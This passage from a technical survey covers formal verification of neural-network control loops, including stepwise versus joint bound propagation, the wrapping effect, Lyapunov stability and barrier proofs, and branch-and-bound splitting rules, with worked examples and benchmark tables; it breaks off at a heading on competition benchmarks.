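| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
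| 100,000 sampled runs | 0.480 | 0.626 | 1.094 s |
| No split | 0.841 | 1.226 | 0.053 s |
| 64 splits | 0.812 | 0.976 | 0.119 s |
| 512 splits | 0.735 | 0.900 | 0.385 s |

Samples can only underestimate the true widths, so each computed width exceeds the true one by at most its difference from the first row. Using 512 splits reduced this difference by 29 percent in x and 54 percent in y, but took seven times as long to run. Such a modest gain from so many cells is expected in this many dimensions, since halving the range of each of the ten uncertain velocities once would take 1,024 cells.

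A program can also split only the variables that matter most. For a quadrotor with a neural network controller, Shen and Chou used eight splits on the three angles that describe its tilt and heading. They measured the ratio of the computed sets' volume to that of densely sampled sets. At five times the original horizon, splitting reduced the median ratio from 18.6 to 6.2, and the share of test trajectories whose bounds grew to infinity fell from 42 to 24 percent. At twice the original horizon, the median ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.0. The drop in infinite bounds is the clearer evidence that splitting helped, because the ratios leave out trajectories with infinite bounds, so the medians with and without splitting may cover different trajectories.

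Shen and Chou also ran immrax, a library based on interval analysis, on the quadrotor's equations. Splitting helped this looser method much less. Its bounds grew to infinity in up to 95 percent of the trials, and the sets remained very loose even when Shen and Chou divided the initial set into 64 cells.

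## From 2022: bounding many time steps singly or as one unrolled graph

The forward methods of 2021 covered several time steps by stepwise propagation, which bounds one step, stores the result as a box and starts the next step from that box. Joint propagation, also known as symbolic or one-shot propagation, instead connects one copy of the one-step graph for each time step and bounds the last state directly as a function of the first. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) object to stepwise propagation because repeating a one-step analysis compounds its errors. Joint propagation avoids part of that error, but its computation grows faster with the number of steps.

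### From the controller to the whole loop

Joint propagation needs a relaxation of the whole closed-loop map g, because the system applies g at every time step. The 2021 methods relaxed the controller and kept the plant's matrices outside the graph. In *DRIP*, Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022) relax g itself, an idea they trace to Chen and colleagues, and use the relaxation to search backward in time. DRIP starts from an obstacle and over-approximates the set of states from which the closed-loop system enters the obstacle at the next step.

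Suppose the inequalities A_T x′ ≤ b_T describe the obstacle, with one row for each of its faces. For each row, the program runs a backward pass through g over a domain D of current states. This gives

M x + n ≤ A_T x′

for all x in D. A state that leads into the obstacle must therefore satisfy M x + n ≤ b_T. Adding these inequalities to D removes states that provably miss the obstacle. The relaxation is usually tighter on the smaller domain, so the program repeats the pass.

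The worked example, u = −ReLU(x) and x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + u + 1), needs two passes to reach the exact answer. If the obstacle contains every next state of at least 0.25, the loop enters it from x ≥ 0.75. On the domain [−1, 1], the joint graph gives x′ ≤ 0.75x − 0.25, so a state that enters the obstacle must have x ≥ 2/3. The second pass uses the smaller domain [2/3, 1], where the controller's ReLU is always active and x′ equals x − 0.5, so it gives exactly x ≥ 0.75.

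With more state variables, the new inequalities cut slanted corners off the box, and the closed formula for the minimum over a box no longer applies. Earlier programs drew a new box around the remaining region, which brought back some of the states they had just removed. DRIP describes the region by its corners v_1, …, v_k instead. Every point of a bounded polytope is a weighted average of the corners:

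x = s_1 v_1 + … + s_k v_k, with s_i ≥ 0 and s_1 + … + s_k = 1

This is a linear layer whose inputs are the weights s_i, so the program can place it in front of the graph. A linear function of the weights is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest coefficient, so its minimum again has a closed formula. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the formula gives a maximum of 1 for x₁ + x₂, while the box around the triangle gives 2. DRIP uses the added layer to compute the neurons' ranges, but its final pass stops just before that layer because the new inequalities must be in terms of the state.

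The layer needs one input per corner, and a box in 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners. For larger systems, DRIP therefore has a variant that uses a box as the domain for the relaxation but keeps the slanted faces in its output.

Everett and colleagues tested DRIP on the double integrator and controller from the 2021 experiments. They measured error as the excess area of the last computed set divided by the true area. Over five time steps, DRIP's error was 371 times smaller than the earlier backward method's. Both methods ran in about 0.3 seconds without partitioning. The improvement reflects the combined effect of the repeated passes, the slanted faces and the corner layer, so it doesn't show how much came from relaxing g instead of the controller. That choice should make little difference for a known linear plant like this one. It matters more for a dynamics network, whose hidden neurons get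 narrower ranges if the controller is in the same graph.

In a second test, a ground robot had to avoid an obstacle. DRIP divided the obstacle into four cells and ran 15 passes for each. It found that every state that could enter the obstacle in one step lay inside it. A trajectory that starts outside the obstacle can therefore never enter it, so bounding a single step proved safety for all time. For longer horizons, DRIP works backward one step at a time, using each computed set as the target for the step before.

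### Two algorithms for a horizon of T steps

Stepwise propagation needs only the graph of one step:

1. Let X_0 be the box of starting states.
2. Bound each component of g over X_t and store the limits as the box X_{t+1}.
3. Repeat step 2 until t + 1 = T.

Joint propagation starts by building a longer graph:

1. Connect T copies of the one-step graph, so that x_T = g(g(…g(x_0)…)).
2. Working forward in time, find the range of every nonlinear operation's input for starting states in X_0.
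3. Run a backward pass from x_T through all copies to x_0, and take the minimum or maximum over X_0.

To bound the intermediate states, the program also runs a backward pass from each x_t. A disturbance adds one input per time step, each with its own box. Both algorithms are sound. The boxes in the first give only the limits of the state variables, not how the variables depend on one another and on the starting state. The second keeps this dependence in its linear bounds.

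### What boxes lose when the state rotates

Take a loop that turns the state by 45 degrees at each step:

x₁′ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, x₂′ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The position and velocity of an undamped spring move like this in suitable units. The map is linear, so it introduces no relaxation error, and any excess comes from storing sets as boxes. Suppose the starting set is the square [−1, 1]². If both coordinates lie in [−w, w], then (x₁ − x₂)/√2 lies in [−√2w, √2w]. Each stored box is therefore √2 times as wide as the one before.

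| Step | Half-width, stepwise | Half-width, joint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 |

After eight steps the state has turned through a full circle, so the true set is the original square again, but the stepwise box has 256 times its area. This growth from repeatedly enclosing the stored set is called the wrapping effect. In the joint pass, the coefficients return to (1, 0) and (0, 1) after eight rotations, so the bound is exact. Even at odd steps, where the true set is a square on its corner, the joint method returns the smallest box that contains it.

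For any linear loop x′ = Ax, let ε be the list of half-widths of the starting box, and let |A| be A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. After t steps, the half-widths are |A|^t ε with stepwise boxes and |A^t| ε with joint propagation. The stepwise half-widths can grow even if the loop is stable. If the example also shrinks the state by 20 percent at each step, the true half-width after eight steps is 0.17, but the stepwise boxes grow by 13 percent per step and reach 2.68. The best argument for joint propagation is that stepwise boxes can make a state that settles look as if it drifts away.

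Partitioning reduces this error slowly. If the program divides the original square into a k by k grid and propagates each cell separately, the union has half-width 1 + 15/k after eight steps of pure rotation. With 100 cells the half-width is 2.5, and reducing it to 1.1 takes 22,500 cells. Storing a better shape takes much less computation here. An octagon whose faces point along the axes and diagonals maps onto itself under a 45-degree turn, so stepwise propagation with eight faces is exact. DRIP's corner layer would let a verifier start each step from such a shape. However, other rotation angles need different faces, and a nonlinear loop may bend the set into a shape that a small number of faces can't fit.

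Wrapping does not occur with a single state variable, because a continuous function maps an interval to another interval, which a one-dimensional box represents exactly. In the worked example, stepwise and joint propagation with the best slopes both return the exact range [−1, 0] after two steps.

Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping affected their own results. Their verifier, CLIPPER, outputs reachable sets as boxes. On three benchmark problems in which the vehicle's heading rotates the set, a tool that uses zonotopes was faster than CLIPPER, and on two of them its final set was also tighter. On the unicycle problem, the zonotope tool took 13 seconds, compared with 79 for CLIPPER.

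Linear bounds aren't the only way to bound a later state directly over the starting set. In 2023, Zhang, Ruan and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, presented DeepNNC, which runs the loop from selected starting states and limits what can happen between them. If two neighbouring starting states a and b lead to the values y_a and y_b, and the result changes by at most L per unit of distance, then every value in between is at least

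(y_a + y_b)/2 − L(b − a)/2

DeepNNC adds a new starting state wherever this limit is lowest, until the limit is close enough to a value it has observed. Each time point is a separate problem, so DeepNNC doesn't store and wrap a set. The proof of soundness requires a large enough L, but the program estimates L from the steepest slope between the states it has tried, multiplied by a safety factor. If the function is much steeper somewhere in between, the estimate can be too small and the bound may be wrong. For several state variables, the method also nests one search inside another, so six variables with 20 values each would take 64 million runs.

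### What a long graph costs

Let N be the number of neurons in one time step, and let r be the time needed to evaluate the one-step graph. A backward pass that starts in step t has to cross about t copies of the graph. If every neuron gets its own pass, the total is roughly

N·r·(1 + 2 + … + T) = N·r·T(T + 1)/2

Stepwise propagation takes about N·r·T, because no pass crosses more than one copy. The joint method therefore needs about 5.5 times as much computation for ten steps and 25.5 times as much for fifty. CROWN's general time complexity of m²n³ for m layers of n neurons also implies that the joint method's computation grows with T², since unrolling multiplies the number of layers by T. If every intermediate bound has its own slopes, the number of slopes grows with T² as well.

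A program can save most of this work by taking the neurons' ranges from stepwise boxes and running only the final passes jointly, as CLIPPER does. It first computes a box for every time step, uses these boxes to build the relaxations of the plant's equations, and applies interval arithmetic inside the controller. The final passes keep the dependence between steps, but the relaxations are based on boxes that may already be far too wide.

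Suppose the rotating loop has an emergency brake whose command is ReLU(x₁ − 3). The true state never exceeds 1.41 in either coordinate, so the brake never acts. At step 4 the stepwise box is [−4, 4]², which gives the brake neuron an input range of [−7, 1] and makes it unstable. Its upper line is (x₁ + 4)/8. The true x₁ is at most 1 at this step, but even over the true values the line's upper bound on the command is as high as 0.625. That error enters the bound on x₅ and widens the ranges of later neurons. A separate backward pass for the brake neuron would give its input the range [−4, −2], so its output would be exactly 0.

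Full backward passes only reduce this effect. A relaxation error in the first step widens neuron ranges in the second, which makes more neurons unstable in the third. Joint propagation removes the error from storing sets, but the errors from relaxing each neuron still accumulate along the graph.

Short graphs have other advantages. A one-step result can hold for all time, as with DRIP's robot. If g maps a set into itself, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there. It is also easier to keep splits at different steps separate. A stepwise program that needs ten cells per step and stores their union as one box examines 500 cells over fifty steps. In an unrolled graph, a split at one step can combine with every split at another, and in the worst case the number of combinations grows exponentially with the horizon. (CLIPPER can also split states inside the graph.) Finally, a stepwise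 program can use any amount of splitting to tighten each box before moving on, which improves the bounds at every later step.

The program can also unroll only a few steps at a time. If it connects k copies, stores a box and repeats, the computation is about N·r·T(k + 1)/2. For the rotating loop, k = 2 is enough, because two turns of 45 degrees map the square onto itself. Over eight steps, this takes 12·N·r, compared with 8·N·r for single steps and 36·N·r for the fully unrolled graph. The half-width after eight steps is exactly 1. CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, uses another compromise, propagating boxes by default and switching to joint bounds at the time steps where the safety check fails.

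### Two and three steps at a time

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) measured how much partial unrolling helps. Their controllers steer from camera images. No formula gives every image a camera might record, so they replace the camera with a generative network, which produces an image from the state and a few variables for lighting and other surroundings. A proof then covers only the images this network can generate and may not hold for a real camera. The loop contains two networks, as it does with a learned dynamics model, but here the learned model replaces the sensor, and the equations of motion are known.

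Cai and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that divides the state space into a grid. For each cell, the earlier method computes an interval of control inputs, puts this interval and the cell's limits into the equations of motion, and marks every cell that the result touches. The next step starts from all marked cells. The new method adds composition, which analyses the equations of motion together with the networks and so keeps the link between state and control input. It also adds unrolling, which analyses several control steps together before rounding the result out to whole cells. A program that unrolls three steps also bounds the intermediate states after the first and second.

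Their first system is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. The state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the grid has 128 by 128 cells. The generator and controller together have eight fully connected ReLU layers. Starting from one cell, the three methods marked the following numbers of cells, and the last column gives the size of the set at which the analysis settled when it started from a large region of the runway:

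| Method | After one step | After two steps | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control interval | 18 | 55 | 661 |
| Composition, one step | 13 | 40 | 383 |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | – | 25 | 240 |

Because the final set no longer changes, it bounds the aircraft's position at all later times too. The earlier method's final set is 175 percent larger than that of the two-step method. Cai and colleagues obtained these results with nnenum, a tool that analyses ReLU networks exactly, rather than with linear bound propagation. They had first tried alpha-beta-CROWN, which supports the tangent in the steering equation, but its first bounds on the steering angle extended beyond 90 degrees. Because the tangent is unbounded near 90 degrees, the verifier returned infinite limits. To use nnenum, they enclosed the equations of motion in linear functions plus an error term.

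The second system did use alpha-beta-CROWN. In it, a car must brake to a halt before reaching a stopped vehicle. The state consists of the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second, divided into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The control step is 0.05 seconds. One version of the generator and controller has eight convolutional layers in total, and the other has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the kind used in Transformers. In simulation, the car collided from 3,463 cells in the first version and 3,517 in the second. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells each method proved safe.

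| Steps unrolled | Convolutional version | Transformer version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 390 |
| 2 | 384 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 5,707 |

The zero in the first row includes cells in which the car is almost stationary and nearly 60 metres from the obstacle. In the slowest row of cells, the car covers at most 0.015 metres per control step, but each cell is 0.6 metres long. If the computed set extends even slightly into the next cell, the program marks the whole cell and starts the next step from all of it. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the marked cells reach the obstacle. With two steps unrolled, the verifier proved the farthest and slowest cell safe.

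With three steps, 38.7 percent of the cells in the convolutional version were neither proved safe nor found unsafe. Lowering the control rate from 20 to 10 times per second reduced this to 7.4 percent, and lowering it to 5 reduced it to 3.5 percent. The car became slightly less safe at these rates, with 1.7 and 4.4 percent more cells leading to a collision in simulation. Because a lower control rate means fewer roundings per second of driving, the results suggest that rounding to the grid caused most of the inconclusive cells. A stepwise program that stores the computed box without rounding would avoid that error, so the experiment probably overstates the advantage of unrolling over ordinary boxes.

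Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because the running time of alpha-beta-CROWN increased with the size of the combined network. But image generators are far larger than the usual dynamics networks, so this limit doesn't directly apply to a loop with a few hundred neurons.

### Carrying a linear function from step to step

DiffReach, which Shen and Chou presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, bounds one step at a time but passes on more than a box. It writes the state at step t as

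x_t = c + Az + r

where z stands for the starting state, A is a matrix of coefficients, and the remainder r can take any value in an interval I for each state variable. The first two terms record how the state depends on where the trajectory started. The remainder covers the errors made so far.

To advance a step, DiffReach places this expression in front of the dynamics network f as an affine layer, much as DRIP does with its corners. The inputs are now z and r, and both lie in boxes. CROWN, with the same slopes for the lower and upper bounds, then encloses the next state in

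W_z z + W_r r + [b, b′]

DiffReach keeps W_z z as the new linear part. It replaces W_r r with an interval and adds that to [b, b′] to get the new remainder. Each step therefore keeps the state's dependence on z but loses the old errors' dependence on one another. Shen and Chou contrast this with earlier tools that convert the state to a plain interval before applying CROWN to a network.

The rotating loop shows how much the linear part saves. Suppose that each step also adds an unknown error of up to 0.01 to each coordinate, as a relaxation or a disturbance would. With the starting square [−1, 1]², the half-widths after eight steps are:

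| What the program keeps between steps | Half-width |
|---|---|
| A box | 16.36 |
| A linear function and an interval | 1.36 |
| The whole graph | 1.10 |

The linear part rotates with the state and contributes exactly 1. The remainder is still a box, so it grows by a factor of √2 per step, and the eight errors add up to 0.36. Joint propagation also rotates each error, which limits their total to 0.10. DiffReach's compromise works well when the errors are small compared with the set. Over a long horizon or with a strongly nonlinear network, the remainder can dominate, and the wrapping effect then returns.

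In the earlier speed test, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than joint CROWN but computed slightly larger sets. The randomly initialized dynamics network had three hidden layers of 96 units, and Shen and Chou bounded ten steps from each of 128 random starting sets. Counting backward passes predicts a speedup of only 5.5 times for ten steps, so most of the difference probably comes from the implementation. DiffReach gives every array a fixed size, which lets a compiler prepare the computation once and a graphics processor handle many sets in parallel. Shen and Chou don't separate these effects, so the factor of 100 doesn't measure the savings from stepwise propagation alone.

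For a learned quadrotor model bounded without splitting, the median ratio of the computed volume to that of densely sampled sets rose from 1.32 at the original horizon to 1.89 at five times that length. In three dimensions, a ratio of 1.89 means sides about 24 percent too long on average. This model is an easy case because its state contains only the quadrotor's position, not its velocities or angles. In a larger test, DiffReach bounded 100 steps of a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in 0.2 seconds. Its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled ones in the position variables.

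The speed comparison was open-loop. The benchmark used DiffReach's discrete-time algorithm with a list of planned control inputs, which are the same for every starting state. With no controller in front of the dynamics network, no control term could cancel part of the state's effect. Shen and Chou explain that the same method can handle a discrete-time feedback controller, and they test neural controllers in continuous time. With feedback, the errors in the control input also depend on the state. A joint pass can combine their effects over several steps, while DiffReach puts them into the remainder. The gap in tightness could therefore be larger than the slight gap in this benchmark, especially for a controller with many unstable neurons.

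## From 2024: branch and bound on the closed-loop graph

DRIP proved a ground robot safe for all time by bounding a single step. A one-step property, such as the state getting closer to its target at every step, can also prove that a loop is stable. The property must hold over a large region, where the bounds from a single backward pass are usually too loose. Since 2024, researchers have proved such properties by branch and bound on the joint graph. The program bounds the property on a cell of states, splits the cell if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats on the smaller cells.

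### One output for stability

Engineers call the energy-like function V in a stability proof a Lyapunov function. V is zero at the equilibrium x*, the target state at which the loop stays put, and positive everywhere else. The loop must reduce it by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a percent of its starting value or less within 50 steps. To check the condition, the program joins the graphs of V and g and subtracts the right-hand side from the left:

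F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)

It then only has to show that F is never positive. This requires one upper bound on F for any number of state variables, whereas a box around the next state requires 2n bounds for n state variables.

The worked example, u = −ReLU(x) and x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + u + 1), settles at x = −1. From 1 the state moves to 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.75 and so on. States below −1 don't move at all, so the box has to start at −1, and V(x) = x + 1 measures the distance that remains. With κ = 0.1,

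F(x) = (x′ + 1) − 0.9(x + 1)

Bounding the two terms separately on [−1, 1] gives F ≤ 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, which is too loose to prove F ≤ 0. On the joint graph, the plant neuron is active and F equals −0.4x + 0.5h − 0.4, where h = ReLU(x). The upper line h ≤ (x + 1)/2 then gives F ≤ −0.15(x + 1), which is at most 0 on this interval, so one pass proves the condition.

### A condition that holds only near the target

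The condition can fail on a larger box. In the example, F equals 0.1x − 0.4 for x ≥ 0, so it is positive for every x above 4. A verifier would therefore report a counterexample on the box [−1, 9], although the condition holds for all states with V below 5.

Those states are enough for a proof. If V(x) < 5 and V shrinks, the next state also has V < 5, so the loop never leaves this set and V keeps shrinking. A set of the form V(x) < ρ is called a sublevel set. The difficulty is that the verifier accepts boxes, while sublevel sets usually have curved edges. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, solve this by moving the restriction into the property. For every x in the box B, they require that

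(F(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) is in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

A state outside the sublevel set satisfies the last part of the condition automatically, so the verifier only has to prove the decrease inside it. If the whole condition holds, every trajectory that starts in B with V < ρ converges to the equilibrium. The proof therefore certifies part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all states whose trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

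Earlier methods first proved that V decreases over all of B, then took the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues show how much of the region of attraction this can miss, using a two-dimensional closed loop that moves every state 10 percent closer to the origin. V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is the square [−1, 1]². The whole square belongs to the region of attraction, but the earlier methods certify only the inscribed disk, which covers 79 percent of it. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill only 8 percent of the box. The new condition can certify the corners because it checks directly that the next state stays in B.

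Li and colleagues explain that alpha-beta-CROWN first rewrites conditions that mix "and" and "or" as a list of "or" clauses joined by "and". It treats each clause as a separate problem, and all of them must pass. For each clause, the graph returns one number per alternative, and a cell passes if at least one of these numbers has a positive lower bound over the whole cell. Here there is one clause for the decrease and one for each face of the box, each with V(x) ≥ ρ as the alternative, so a plant with six state variables has 13 clauses.

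In the example with ρ = 5, neither alternative passes on all of [−1, 9]. The bound on F is 0.05(x + 1), which reaches 0.5, and V − 5 falls to −5. Cutting the box at its midpoint, x = 4, settles the question:

| Cell | Upper bound on F | Lower bound on V − 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 9] | 0.5 | −5 | Undecided |
| [−1, 4] | 0 | −5 | Passes by the decrease |
| [4, 9] | 0.5 | 0 | Passes by V ≥ ρ |

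This works only if the cut is exactly at 4. A cell with 4 in its interior contains some states that satisfy only the first alternative and others that satisfy only the second, so it can't pass, however small it is. With ρ = 4.9, both alternatives hold between 3.9 and 4, so any cell narrower than 0.1 passes. A verifier can therefore approach the largest valid ρ but will usually stop just below it. Yang and colleagues search for it by bisection, which takes a full verification run for every value of ρ they try.

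### Bound, discard, split

The procedure that Li and colleagues describe for splitting the box of states has five steps:

1. Put the whole box B on a list of open cells.
2. Take a batch of cells off the list and bound the property on all of them at once.
3. Discard the cells that pass.
4. Cut each remaining cell in half along one state variable and put both halves on the list.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty, which proves the property for all of B.

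As in guided partitioning, only the difficult parts of the box end up in small cells. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cells in one batch, which delays the exponential growth seen with uniform grids but does not remove it. The program also looks for counterexamples throughout. It first searches the whole box, then tries a single pass without splitting, and later searches individual cells, where a violation is easier to find.

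The program can shrink some cells without splitting them. On [−1, 9], the bound on V already shows that every state from 4 upwards passes, so the program could now bound only [−1, 4]. Li and colleagues mention an extension, Clip-and-Verify, that uses linear constraints in this way to remove parts of a cell and tighten its intermediate bounds.

The equilibrium needs special treatment because F is exactly 0 there, which leaves no margin for relaxation error. For example, the loop x′ = 0.5x with V(x) = |x| gives F = −0.4|x|. On a cell [−h, h], the tightest linear upper bound on |0.5x| is the constant 0.5h, and any linear lower bound on |x| is at most 0 at x = 0. The upper bound on F at the equilibrium is therefore at least 0.5h, so the cell fails verification however small it is. Splitting the cell at x = 0 makes both absolute values linear on each half, and both halves pass. Yang and colleagues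 changed the splitting rule of alpha-beta-CROWN to favour splits through the equilibrium.

In their example, Li and colleagues require only that F < 10⁻⁶, a tolerance that slightly weakens the conclusion. With κ = 0.1, the value of V at the next step is less than 0.9V + 10⁻⁶, so V is guaranteed to settle at or below 10⁻⁵, but not to converge to zero.

### Stability proofs for nonlinear plants

Yang and colleagues applied this to plants whose equations include sines, cosines and limits on the control input. Their V is either a quadratic function or the sum of a weighted distance from x* and the absolute difference between a network's output at x and at x*. Both forms are positive away from the equilibrium by construction, so the verifier doesn't have to check this.

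The verifiers were compared on the same networks, which were trained with DITL, a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues that verifies by mixed-integer programming. PVTOL is a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions.

| Plant | State variables | alpha-beta-CROWN | DITL's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
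| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| PVTOL | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Starting the program accounts for most of the 11.3 seconds on the pendulum. On the larger plants, alpha-beta-CROWN was 3.5 and 8.9 times faster. The PVTOL times are not for complete proofs. Yang and colleagues found that DITL's code had skipped parts of the box, and they skipped the same parts to keep the comparison fair. With the error corrected, DITL's verifier failed on this plant.

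They also trained their own controllers and Lyapunov functions. Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 39 seconds for path tracking and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The "or" clause was essential for the quadrotor, because when they required the decrease over the whole box instead, a gradient search always found violations during training.

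In two further loops, the controller receives only sensor readings. The pendulum's controller receives the angle but not the speed, and the quadrotor's receives six distances from a laser scanner. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from these readings. The estimation error becomes part of the state to verify, which doubles the number of variables. The graph contains the plant's equations twice, once for the true state and once for the estimate, together with the controller, the observer and V. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, which has eight variables. Yang and colleagues describe these as the first formal stability proofs of their kind for neural controllers that use only sensor readings, but acknowledge that the number of dimensions remains moderate.

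### A barrier network on a learned plant

Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, come closer to a loop with a learned plant. In their setting, a ReLU network f gives the next state of the whole loop, including the controller. They want to prove that the state never enters a forbidden region, whether or not it converges. For this they use a barrier function, a function b that satisfies

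b(f(x)) − γb(x) ≤ 0 for every x with b(x) ≤ 0

where γ is a constant that isn't negative. If b(x) ≤ 0, then b(f(x)) ≤ γb(x) ≤ 0, so a state in the region b ≤ 0 stays there forever. The loop is safe if this region contains no forbidden states.

The barrier b is also a network, so feeding the output of f into b gives one longer ReLU network. CROWN can bound this network without relaxing any sines or products from equations of motion. The same construction works if f consists of a controller and a dynamics network joined in one graph.

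Training doesn't guarantee that b satisfies the condition everywhere, so Vaisi and colleagues look for a region where it does. Their algorithm first uses a network verifier to find safe states at which the inequality holds. It then looks among these states for a connected piece of the region b ≤ 0. This search requires a barrier network with only one hidden layer. Each neuron changes sign along a flat surface, and b is linear in each region between these surfaces, so the algorithm can go through the linear regions one by one.

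A discrete-time state can also jump. Suppose b ≤ 0 on [0, 1] and [3, 4], but only the first interval is safe. A step from 0.9 to 3.5 can satisfy the inequality and still end in an unsafe state. Vaisi and colleagues therefore limit how far one step can go, using a bound on how fast f changes, and require b to be positive everywhere else within that distance.

An "or" clause can also express a barrier condition. For continuous-time loops, Li and colleagues require that at each state, either the barrier inequality holds or the state lies outside a given set. Their formulation allows a barrier network of any depth, but the user has to supply a set that works as a whole, whereas the algorithm of Vaisi and colleagues can extract a usable piece from a barrier that fails elsewhere.

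### Which side to split

Step 4 of the procedure leaves open which state variable to cut. The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the cell. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that also looks at the linear bound F(x) ≥ a·x + d from the last pass, where F now stands for a quantity that has to be positive. It cuts the side with the largest product

|a_i|(u_i − l_i)

This product is how much the bound changes from one end of side i to the other. For the bound 3x₁ − 0.1x₂ + d, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 10], the products are 3 and 1. The rule cuts x₁, while the longest-side rule would cut x₂.

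Which side is longest also depends on the units. A position range of 2 metres is numerically smaller than an angle range of 3 radians, but larger if written as 200 centimetres. The product of coefficient and range stays the same, because the coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the range grows.

Neither rule measures how much a cut would tighten the relaxations, and the product can be misleading. In the variant of the example with a stronger plant, x′ = x − 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5), optimizing only the final slope gave the constant lower bound −1.5. The coefficient of x is zero, so x gets the lowest possible score, but cutting at x = 0 would raise the lower limit to its true value, −1. If the loop had a second state variable with a tiny nonzero coefficient, the rule would cut that one first. Li and colleagues also note that the rule doesn't always do better than cutting the longest side.

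### Splitting neurons and other operations

The program can split on the sign of a neuron's input instead of cutting the cell, using beta multipliers to enforce each case. Cutting the cell is usually the better choice when the graph has few inputs, such as four state variables feeding hundreds of neurons, because cutting one variable narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it, in both networks. Splitting neurons is more useful when there are many inputs, such as 3,072 pixel values, since halving the range of one pixel changes almost nothing.

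Neuron splits can also help when there are few state variables, if most of the error comes from one neuron. Suppose that neuron's input is the sum of six state variables with equal ranges. Halving the range of the sum by cutting the cell requires halving all six sides, which makes 64 cells, while splitting on the neuron's input makes only two cases.

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it linear on each side, but no split makes a sine, a tanh or a product exactly linear. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, extends these splits to general nonlinear operations. Li and colleagues describe it as partitioning the operations' input ranges and optimizing multipliers for the resulting constraints. For example, a sine with inputs in [0, π] can be bounded below by the line 0 and above by its horizontal tangent at 1, which leaves a gap of 1. After a split at π/2, the secant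 and the midpoint tangent on each half are at most 0.27 apart. Because some error remains, the program may have to split the same sine again.

Any operation can now be a candidate for splitting, so choosing one takes more work. Akinwande and colleagues explain that GenBaB estimates the benefit of each split using linear bounds that lead directly from the candidate operation to the input, which avoids a full backward pass for every candidate. By the argument about inputs, GenBaB's splits should beat state splits when a few sines or products with many contributing variables cause most of the error, and do worse when the error is spread over many operations that share a few state variables.

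### Splitting states in the middle of the horizon

When the graph is unrolled over many steps, CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, can also split the range of a state variable at any time step. For example, one case covers the trajectories with x₁₅ ≤ 0 and the other covers those with x₁₅ ≥ 0. Splitting at step 0 is the same as splitting the starting box.

Splitting a later variable in the loop can tighten bounds that splitting the starting box barely changes. In the loop x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, with a disturbance w_t in [−1, 1] at each step, the starting state hardly matters after ten steps, and x₁₀ ranges over almost all of [−2, 2]. Splitting the starting box therefore leaves this range practically unchanged. Splitting the last disturbance's range in half narrows the range of x₁₀ by a quarter in each branch. Splitting x₁₀ itself at zero halves its range in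 each branch, which tightens every relaxation at the next step.

Each half needs its own relaxations, so CLIPPER restarts stepwise propagation from that half and computes new boxes for the later steps. It then runs a backward pass over the remaining horizon and checks the requirement, which both halves must meet.

To choose between state splits and neuron splits, CLIPPER computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each node and uses the gradient's magnitude as the expected improvement. It splits the range at the midpoint, or at the grid point nearest the midpoint if the relaxation of the plant's equations requires it.

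Akinwande and colleagues compared splits at any time step with splits of the starting box only, using 96 cells in both cases:

| Problem | Where CLIPPER splits | Time | Volume of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Starting box only | 86.1 s | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | Any time step | 107.9 s | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Starting box only | 2,272 s | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Any time step | 2,619 s | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

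Splitting at any step made the final sets 1.4 times smaller in volume for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for the attitude problem. These problems have four and six state variables, so the sides of the boxes shrank by only about 8 percent on average. The runs took 25 and 15 percent longer, respectively. That extra time could have gone to splitting the starting box into more cells, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap this would have closed.

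CLIPPER never chose a neuron split on the benchmark problems. Akinwande and colleagues explain that most of the error came from the plant's equations. Only seven of the 500 neurons in the unicycle's controller were unstable in the initial pass. If a network modeled the dynamics, the plant's error would come from neurons too. It is still an open question whether neuron splits would then help.

### The competition benchmarks

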